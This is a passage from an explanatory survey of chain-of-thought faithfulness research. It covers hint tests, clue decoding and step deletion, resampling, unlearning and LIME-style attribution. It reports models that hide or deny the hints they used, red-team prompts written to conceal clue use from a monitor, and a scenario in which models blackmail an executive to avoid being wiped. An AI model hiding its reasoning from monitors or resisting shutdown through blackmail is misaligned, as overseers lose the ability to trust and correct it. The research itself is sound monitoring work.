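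Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned half the groups about possible spurious signals. For a defective classifier, the median rating without explanations was 4. Among people who had received no warning, every kind of explanation lowered it to 3, the midpoint of the scale. Among those who had been warned, TCAV lowered it to 2, the only median below the midpoint, and the other explanations lowered it to 3.

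*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods differently and concludes, more hopefully, that some may detect spurious signals nobody suspected. But a user who sees one network and only untagged pictures has little reason to look for a tag.

### The hint test

For a reasoning trace, the experimenter plants the cue in the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
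2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint. The share of traces that do is the disclosure rate.

Zhou and colleagues forced their networks to depend on the planted feature. Here the experimenter infers the dependence from the changed answer, which is weaker evidence.

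Turpin and colleagues applied this idea to chains of thought in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models. Some hints were neutral, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. The hints were sometimes wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one,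 and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Anthropic also trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would disclose more. The disclosure rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow them over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

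Disclosure rates appear to depend on the test as much as on the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with openly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's test. Overall, the models disclosed two types of social-pressure hint least often (35.5% and 53.9%), and leaked grading code and unauthorised access most often (77.7% and 79.4%). In Anthropic's test, however, R1 disclosed unauthorised access especially rarely.

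*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that wrong hints cut the accuracy of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the wrong hints 51% of the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Outsiders often can't run this test on the traces of the newest commercial models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which expose only a summary of their reasoning, so a low score might mean that the trace omitted the hint or that the summary did.

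Results also vary with the judge, usually a second language model that decides whether a trace mentions the hint. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford counts as a mention. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) requires the trace to record a decision to act on the cue. A trace that notes the user's preference once and then praises the same option on other grounds would fail this stricter test, even though it mentions the cue. Changing the judge from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.6-Luna raised the rate for every model, but their ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.846).

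A judge can also agree with human labels most of the time and still be poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava report that their judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. For example, suppose that 16 of 100 traces mention the hint, and the judge finds 5 of them but wrongly flags 9 others. It is right about 80 traces, but only 5 of its 14 flags are correct. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about 84 traces.

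### How many answers would have moved anyway?

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have switched to the hinted option even without the hint. A trace isn't unfaithful if it omits a hint that had no effect, and counting such traces understates how often traces mention the hints that did change the answer.

Suppose an experimenter adds hints to 400 four-option questions. Afterwards 120 answers have moved to the hinted option, and 40 have moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hint. Nothing in the prompt favoured those two options, so the 40 moves are noise, about 20 for each. The hinted option would have attracted about 20 such moves too, which leaves 100 that the hint caused. If 30 traces mention the hint, disclosure is 30/120 = 25% before the correction and 30/100 = 30% after it. In general, with $n$ options,

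$$\text{corrected disclosure}=\frac{k}{m_h-\dfrac{m_o}{n-2}}$$

where $k$ is the number of traces that mention the hint, $m_h$ the number of moves to the hinted option and $m_o$ the number of moves to the others.

The paper by Chen and colleagues includes a correction of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the correction assumes a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option, as the calculation above does. METR objects that a model may have ruled out one or two options and be guessing among the rest. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints that had no effect, the model would have seemed to use the hints without mentioning them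 in those 16 answers.

The table shows how the example changes with the amount of noise, assuming all 30 mentions come from answers that the hint really moved.

| Noise among the 120 moves | Moves caused by the hint | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 25% |
| 20 | 100 | 30% |
| 40 | 80 | 37.5% |
| 90 | 30 | 100% |

If the models disclosed every hint they used, a 25% disclosure rate would mean that three-quarters of the moves were noise, so chance probably can't explain rates that low. The correction can also overstate disclosure, because a model might mention the professor's opinion and still reach the same option on its own. If the models mentioned the hint as often in the 20 noise moves as in the other 100, the uncorrected 25% would be correct. Running the questions a second time without hints would at least measure the noise directly.

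In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, every Claude model has a higher rate for wrong hints than for right ones. Chance may be part of the reason, since a model that switches to the right answer may have worked it out on its own.

Better test design can make the correction largely unnecessary. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without help, and the questions are open-ended instead of multiple choice. A model that switches from a correct answer to the wrong answer in the hint is unlikely to have done so by chance.

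### Is it unfaithful to leave the hint out?

If a surrogate has a coefficient for every word, a coefficient of zero tells the reader that the word had no effect. A trace makes no such claim about everything it leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava, who see such omissions as incompleteness, therefore treat the hint test as a measure of reporting and not of faithfulness. They ran the test on three small models, using a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares that marked the suggested option. At least 80% of the traces failed in every setting. (Many of the same traces pass other tests of faithfulness.)

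They first argue that a single trace is only a sample. They drew 128 answers to each question, kept those that followed the hint, and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ traces would mention it, which they call faithful@k. With the professor hint, faithful@k reached about 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k=16$, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the metadata and black squares hints, it hardly rose. They take the rise with the professor hint as a sign that many of the traces that left out the hint were merely incomplete.

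This scoring method is generous to the model. If each trace has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is $1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$. Someone who reads only one trace still has an 87% chance of finding no mention of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the concern about selecting favourable traces, and reply that random disclosure should have risen similarly for every hint. But a curve would also be flat if the chance of a mention were close to zero.

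Their second argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the trace from the influence that bypasses it. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for each. $p_h$ is the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. The two effects, averaged over questions, are

$$\text{direct}=p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

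To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the question but keeps the trace the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter gives the model the question without the hint, along with the trace it wrote when the hint was present. If that trace alone makes the hinted answer more likely, it carries some of the hint's influence.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. Metadata mostly affected the answer directly, while black squares mostly affected it through the trace. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the metadata traces slightly lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

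This is good evidence that such traces aren't just decoration, but a reader looking for undue influence still learns nothing from a trace that argues for option C without mentioning the professor. An outright denial is harder to excuse as an incomplete explanation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier cases in which models used hints in a question but wrote that they saw none.

Training models to use the right words would not settle the matter either. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions together with their answers and asked it to write reasoning that led from one to the other. They measured how strongly the visible answer steered the writing:

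$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[H(r_t\mid Q,r_{<t})-H(r_t\mid Q,A,r_{<t})\Bigr]$$

$H$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token $r_t$, given the question $Q$ and the text so far, with or without the answer $A$. The more the answer reduces that uncertainty, the more the trace depends on the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end increased this dependence, but a judge that searched the trace for the answer's words would have recorded an improvement because some of them had been removed.

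### Hints that take work to use

Most hints in these tests give the answer away, so a model can use them without writing anything down. METR built 131 clues, some of them much harder to use. One gave the answer as (123 × 456 + 789) − 49,956, which comes to 6,921. METR asked each model to decode the clues immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If it succeeded at most 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought. The questions were hard maths problems with whole-number answers, and METR kept only those that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

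METR examined 21,272 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B in which the model needed a chain of thought to decode the clue. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it decoded the clue nor mentioned using it.

METR's standard here was looser than Anthropic's. A trace passes if it contains every major step of the decoding, even if it misdescribes where the numbers came from. In METR's invented example, a trace attributes a multiplication to a dream and then carries it out correctly. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. This fits the argument from working memory, because the model has to write out the calculation but doesn't have to state why it is doing it.

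METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect from the problem, the trace and the answer that the model had used a clue, without seeing the clue itself. It flagged 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clue was trivial, o3 flagged 99% of the traces that used it, on average. In an ordinary hint test, the judge is told which hint to look for, like the people Adebayo and colleagues had warned. METR told o3 that clues were involved, but not what they were.

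There are three reasons to expect lower figures outside the experiment. The traces with clues came from problems too hard for the model and the traces without clues from problems it could solve, so the detector may have picked up on that difference. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The 21,272 traces came from only about 55 clues per model, many built from the same templates.

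METR tried to break its own result by having professional red-teamers spend 119 hours writing prompts meant to hide the use of clues. One prompt had the model speak like a caveman and receive its answers from trees and stars. The detector still caught the use of clues, partly because the traces looked odd. But METR expects that traces may show no sign of influences that need no reasoning, such as a job applicant's race or a wish to agree with the user.

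Planted hints are artificial, and some researchers test models without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin et al. (2025) found models arguing for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X.

### Planting a thought in the trace

An experimenter can also plant the cause in the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the scientists. The experimenters began the model's trace with an instruction to leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the instruction itself. Some instructions gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups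 had exploited Einstein's name, while others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans.

Over 45,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time without an injected thought. With one, it appeared between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of reason. Hao and colleagues then asked the model why it had left the item out, and counted a reply as disclosure if the model gave the injected reason as its own.

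| Model | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The other replies typically gave respectable reasons unrelated to the injected one, such as a wish for diversity among scientific fields.

These averages cover all 100 samples for each question, apparently including lists that still contained the expected item. When the reason was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of samples, so those replies had no omission to explain. If none of them counted as disclosure, its disclosure rate among the lists that omitted the item would be about 63%, not 35%. The same adjustment would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so the finding about extreme reasons still holds.

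The experiment tests what models write when someone questions them afterwards. The first trace explicitly contained the cause because the experimenters had put it there, so reading that trace was a better way to learn why Einstein was missing than asking the model.

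## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A trace can mention the right cue even if the model did not use what it wrote. Step interventions test whether the model used the trace by deleting or changing part of it and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers test feature attributions in much the same way. A problem with both kinds of test is that the edited input may be unlike anything the model normally receives.

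### Deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest

In a deletion test, the experimenter removes features one at a time, from the explanation's highest-ranked to its lowest, and plots the model's output against the number removed. A better ranking should make the output fall faster. In an image, "removing" a pixel usually means replacing it with a neutral colour.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that a network may fail on a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out because the image is off-distribution, or unlike those it was trained on, even if the missing pixels held nothing useful. They instead made the same kind of deletion in every training and test image, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has learned that flat patches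 carry no information, poor accuracy probably means that the deletions removed something useful.

A standard network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When the experimenters removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, not from lost information.

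Retraining also changed the verdict on the explanations. Three common gradient-based methods looked good in the ordinary deletion test. After retraining, deleting the pixels they ranked highest did less damage than deleting pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. (The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP.)

Retraining has its own drawbacks. It produces a different network from the one the explanation was about. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test persistently favours blurry attributions.

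Retraining a language model for each set of deletions from a reasoning trace would take a lot of compute, and monitoring requires information about the model in use, not a retrained one. Most experimenters have therefore edited traces without retraining and accepted the risk that the model responds to the edit itself, or even identifies it as a sign of a test.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

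In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four interventions on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

- **Truncation:** They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer.
- **Mistakes:** A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the first model continued from there.
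- **Paraphrase:** A second model, which could not see the question, reworded the opening sentences, and the first model continued.
- **Filler:** They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

For the first two tests, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the edit, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer. The table gives the results for five of the eight question sets.

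| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model got nearly all the easy science questions right without reasoning, so a trace had little to change. More surprisingly, answers to the logic questions depended on the trace more than answers in any other set except algebra, yet writing one raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a trace can evidently change answers without improving them.

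In one algebra question, the model's answer depended on the written steps. In an imaginary population, 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. The dots did not help either, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. (The models that Pfau and colleagues taught to use dots had special training for it.)

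Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums, too, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. But a larger model can also solve more problems without written steps, and then an unchanged answer shows only that the trace was unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. They meant each test to rule out one way the written reasoning could be unfaithful, since they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning.

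Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, changed one number in GPT-4's solutions to grade-school maths problems by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. Even on problems that GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its reasoning, it did so 65% of the time.

Although GPT-4 could not have solved those problems silently, it may have been able to correct one wrong number that way. A reader of Gao's post suggested that the model treats the altered number as a typo. If the cafeteria trace said "23 − 20 = 5", a model could redo the subtraction and carry on from 3. The unchanged answer would then show that the model had checked its trace rather than ignored it.

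### AttriCoT applies LIME's recipe to reasoning

The tests above measure the effect on the final answer. AttriCoT, a method from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimates how much each part of the question and the trace contributes to every later part. It works much like LIME:

1. **Split the text into units.** These are sentences or lines of the question, and paragraphs of the trace and the answer.
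2. **Delete** one unit at a time.
3. **Query.** Run the model over the shortened text and record how probable it finds each of the later units. The model does not write anything new.
4. **Fit** a linear model to those probabilities.

With all the units numbered in order, the linear model for unit $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t\mid\text{earlier units kept})\approx\gamma_t+\sum_{j<t}\beta_{j,t}\,z_j$$

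Here $y_t$ is the text of unit $t$, and $|y_t|$ is its length in tokens. The variable $z_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_{j,t}$ is the importance of unit $j$ for unit $t$. If deleting a step lowers the average log probability of a later step from −0.1 to −0.6, the earlier step's importance for the later one is 0.5.

In the default version, the linear fit adds no information beyond the deletions themselves. Each coefficient has exactly one deletion, and the original text fixes the constant, so the fit is always perfect and each coefficient equals the fall in log probability when its unit is deleted. In LIME, a large leftover error indicates that a linear model is a poor description, but here that error is always zero. A second version also deletes randomly chosen pairs of units, which takes twice as much computation.

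The developers evaluated the scores with a deletion curve. For each unit, they removed the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. They tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets. The closest competitor was a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, a paper described below. This method also deletes one sentence at a time, but measures the change in the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of only those the model wrote. The table shows how much larger the area under the curve was for AttriCoT than for the stronger version of that method.

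| Dataset | Gain across the four models |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 3% to 19% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | about 0% to 4% |

The paper's headline figure for GSM8K, up to 15–30%, is higher than the results against this stronger version. Deleting pairs improved the GSM8K scores by less than 1%. AttriCoT had a much bigger advantage over asking a model to rank the steps in its own trace. On GSM8K its scores were 1.8 to 2.5 times as high, so these models were poor at identifying which steps their answers depended on.

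The comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT ranks units by the same quantity that the test measures. Hooker's objection also applies, because the test removes up to a fifth of the earlier text, and a step may score highly because removing it leaves an odd gap. Even so, the scores can point to patterns worth investigating. The question's influence was strong at the start of a trace, faded, and grew again in the second half, peaking later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest the models were going back to the question to check their answers, but have not yet confirmed this.

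### When either of two steps would be enough

Suppose a trace reaches the same result in two steps, each using a different method, and either step alone is enough for the model to give its answer. Deleting just one step doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. AttriCoT's default version would therefore give each step a score of 0, even though deleting both would change the answer.

A step's Shapley value is its average effect over the orders in which the steps could be added. Whichever step comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. Gao gives a similar example in which a model takes a vote among three numbers. Changing one number has little effect, but each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

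| How the two steps affect the answer | Score from deleting one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each contributes half | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 |

As with the vault's keys, Shapley values alone cannot distinguish the first three cases from one another. Single deletions alone cannot distinguish the first case from the last, which is the distinction that matters when calling a step decorative. Using both scores distinguishes all four cases.

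Calculating both is rarely practical. An exact Shapley calculation for a trace of 30 steps involves more than a billion subsets. AttriCoT's pair deletions take less computation, and deleting the right pair would expose the redundancy. But a text of 100 units contains 4,950 pairs, and the method tries only 100, so it has about a 2% chance of deleting any particular pair.

Redundancy may also be more common in stronger models. Gao calculated Shapley values for the numbers in one worked example and measured how widely each token's dependence was spread. For an early GPT-3 model, the spread was equivalent to an even split among 2.2 numbers, and for GPT-4 among 3.1. If that holds beyond one example, single edits will make capable models look less dependent on their traces than they are. (Another reader objected that Shapley values assume steps can arrive in any order, whereas the steps of a trace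 come in a fixed one.)

Deleting steps one at a time without changing the answer doesn't show that the steps are decorative, because reasoning models often repeat and check their results, and one repetition can make up for the loss of another. Deleting the whole trace is a stronger test, but it is still inconclusive if the answer stays the same. The model may have a silent route to the answer as well as the written one, as in the models studied by Dutta and colleagues, and may have used both when the trace was present. In that case, the trace contributed to the answer even though it wasn't needed.

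### Letting the model write the replacement

Hooker and colleagues adapted the network to the altered images. Resampling instead adapts the alteration to the model, by replacing part of the chain of thought with text that the model might have written itself.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, stopped a model just before a chosen sentence and let it continue 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. A new sentence with the same meaning would reveal nothing about the original's importance, so they counted only replacements that meant something different:

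$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is its replacement. $A$ is the answer that follows $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer that follows $T_i$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same.

They applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard maths problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so each took about 14,400 continuations, while AttriCoT needs one pass through the model per unit. By this measure, the most important sentences were usually those that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Truncation instead singled out sentences that carried out calculations.

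One trace shows why the two methods disagree. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted five digits of four bits each, for a total of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and from then on its continuations were much more likely to reach 19. Truncation missed this turning point because it made the model answer immediately after making the plan, before it could carry the plan out.

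During resampling, the model may bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, and counted the rounds this took. In their scenario, a model reads emails saying that its company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models.

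Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them barely affected the outcome (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations, though they do not consider this definitive. The email about the wipe was still in the prompt, so these statements may only have repeated a motive that the model could take from there. Deleting them would then have little effect even if self-preservation was the motive.

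They also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model or from a different trace by the same model had effects close to zero on average. Sentences the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of insertions of its own sentences. Tests that insert foreign text, including the mistakes used by Lanham and colleagues, may therefore understate how much models depend on their traces.

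The same method can locate the influence of a hint that a trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's opinion made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. They took the opening sentences of a trace written with the hint, placed them after the question without the hint, and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the opening got longer, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint, which suggests that the model reconsidered less. A monitor that looks for one false or suspicious sentence might find nothing in such a trace.

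In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose CVs differed only in names suggesting race and gender. Models almost never mention such influences in their traces. But on average, the kinds of sentence in the trace accounted statistically for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. Some sentences, for instance, described a candidate as overqualified, which made an interview less likely. The text therefore mattered to the decision even though it didn't state the reason for the difference.

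### Removing a step from the model's weights

Deleting a step from the text does not remove the information stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that edits to the text test only whether the answer is consistent with the trace. They wanted to know whether the trace matches what is stored in the parameters.

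They trained the model briefly to make one step from its trace less likely, then asked the question again and had it answer without reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful. They repeated this for every step, starting from the original model each time.

The training might have damaged the model more generally, so they also tested it on other questions. When Llama-3-8B unlearned steps about school science, the probability of those steps fell by 43% on average. The model kept 98.3% of its answers to other questions from the same set, and its score on a general exam fell from 63.9 to 63.8.

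Across four models and four sets of questions, unlearning a step often changed the answer. Tutek and colleagues treat the share of answers that changed as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer stays the same, the trace may be unfaithful, but the training may also have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. In a separate study, people did not judge the steps that mattered most in this test to be plausible explanations.

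Zaman and Srivastava point out that the unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. That excludes hard problems where the model needs written reasoning, which is where the case for monitoring is strongest. Unlearning examines whether a written step corresponds to knowledge the model uses when it answers without written reasoning, while resampling examines whether the model uses the step once it has written it.

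### Using a step and describing the computation

The sum 36 + 59 shows why these two questions have different answers. In the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer first and then claimed to have carried the one. Suppose it had instead written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first and used that line to work out 95. Deleting the line could then change the answer, and AttriCoT or resampling would correctly score it as important. But the line would not show how the model produced the 15, which might have come from something like a lookup table.

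In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) tested whether a model's written steps are enough to reach the answer. A second model, equipped with tools such as a calculator, received the steps without the question. On grade-school maths, it recovered 98.1% of the answers that the first model had got right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it recovered 38.5%. Like the coverage scores of Emmons and colleagues, these figures measure how complete the steps were, not whether the first model used them.

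Measurements inside the model can help check the behavioural tests. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results agreed only loosely with resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is natural, because blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that does not normally occur.

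The internal signal that Li and colleagues tracked after inserting a flawed step is similarly limited. It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. A lasting shift shows that the flawed step affected how the model represented safety, but it doesn't show which calculation led to the answer. Li and colleagues also derived the direction with the model's reasoning switched off and assumed that it meant the same thing with reasoning switched on.

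Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect an answer before it appears in the text. In the binary-digits problem, a probe could have correctly detected "20" as the model's answer before sentence 13, but the model later changed it. Resampling can show when an answer has settled. Bogdan and colleagues treated a model as having reached its answer once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Anything the model writes after that point has almost no effect on the answer, but may still be an accurate check of the work that produced it.

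## Does the explanation predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs?

Anyone can check a surrogate's predictions by running a new input through both the surrogate and the model. For example, the equal-weight line for the vault predicts 1/4 when only one key is present, but the real output is 0. However, a different neighbourhood can produce a very different surrogate. A reasoning trace doesn't come with a neighbourhood, so anyone who tests it this way has to choose one.

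### The slope depends on the width

Suppose a model takes one number and outputs its cube, $f(x)=x^3$, and someone wants to explain its output at $x=0$. The tangent there is flat, which suggests that the input doesn't matter. A straight line fitted by least squares to inputs spread evenly from $-a$ to $a$ has the slope

$$\frac{\int_{-a}^{a}x\cdot x^3\,dx}{\int_{-a}^{a}x^2\,dx}=\frac{2a^5/5}{2a^3/3}=\frac{3a^2}{5}$$

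| Line | Slope | Prediction at x = 0.5 (true output 0.125) | Prediction at x = 2 (true output 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit over [−1, 1] | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Fit over [−2, 2] | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

None of these slopes is a mistake. The tangent suits someone who will change $x$ by a hundredth, and the steepest line suits someone who may change it by 2. R-squared doesn't help with the choice, because it is 0.84 for every value of $a$.

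In LIME, the kernel width $\sigma$ has the same role as $a$. If the altered inputs are spread evenly along the number line and weighted by closeness as in LIME, the slope is $3\sigma^2/2$, so doubling $\sigma$ makes the feature look four times as important. LIME also usually sorts numerical values into quartiles before fitting, which makes the coefficients even harder to interpret. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that this sorting loses information about how the output changes close to the input. They cite a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature. The constant of proportionality differs between features, so a larger coefficient need not mean a steeper slope.

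A linear surrogate fails on some models at any width. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up (exclusive-or). Whether the first switch is up or down, the light is on for one of the second switch's two positions. The equal-weight linear fit therefore has slopes of 0 for both switches and predicts 1/2 everywhere, although flipping either switch always changes the light. Its R-squared is 0, so the reader can at least see that the fit is poor. Giving more weight to inputs near (1,1), where both switches are up, makes both slopes negative. The surrogate then correctly predicts that lowering one switch turns the light on, but wrongly predicts that lowering both would raise the output even more.

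### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and several based on gradients, fit a linear surrogate to the model. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. When two of them disagree about a prediction, each may be accurate for its own neighbourhood of altered inputs.

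Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of allowed surrogates, such as all linear models, and let

$$d(f,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\max_{x}\,\ell(f,g,x)$$

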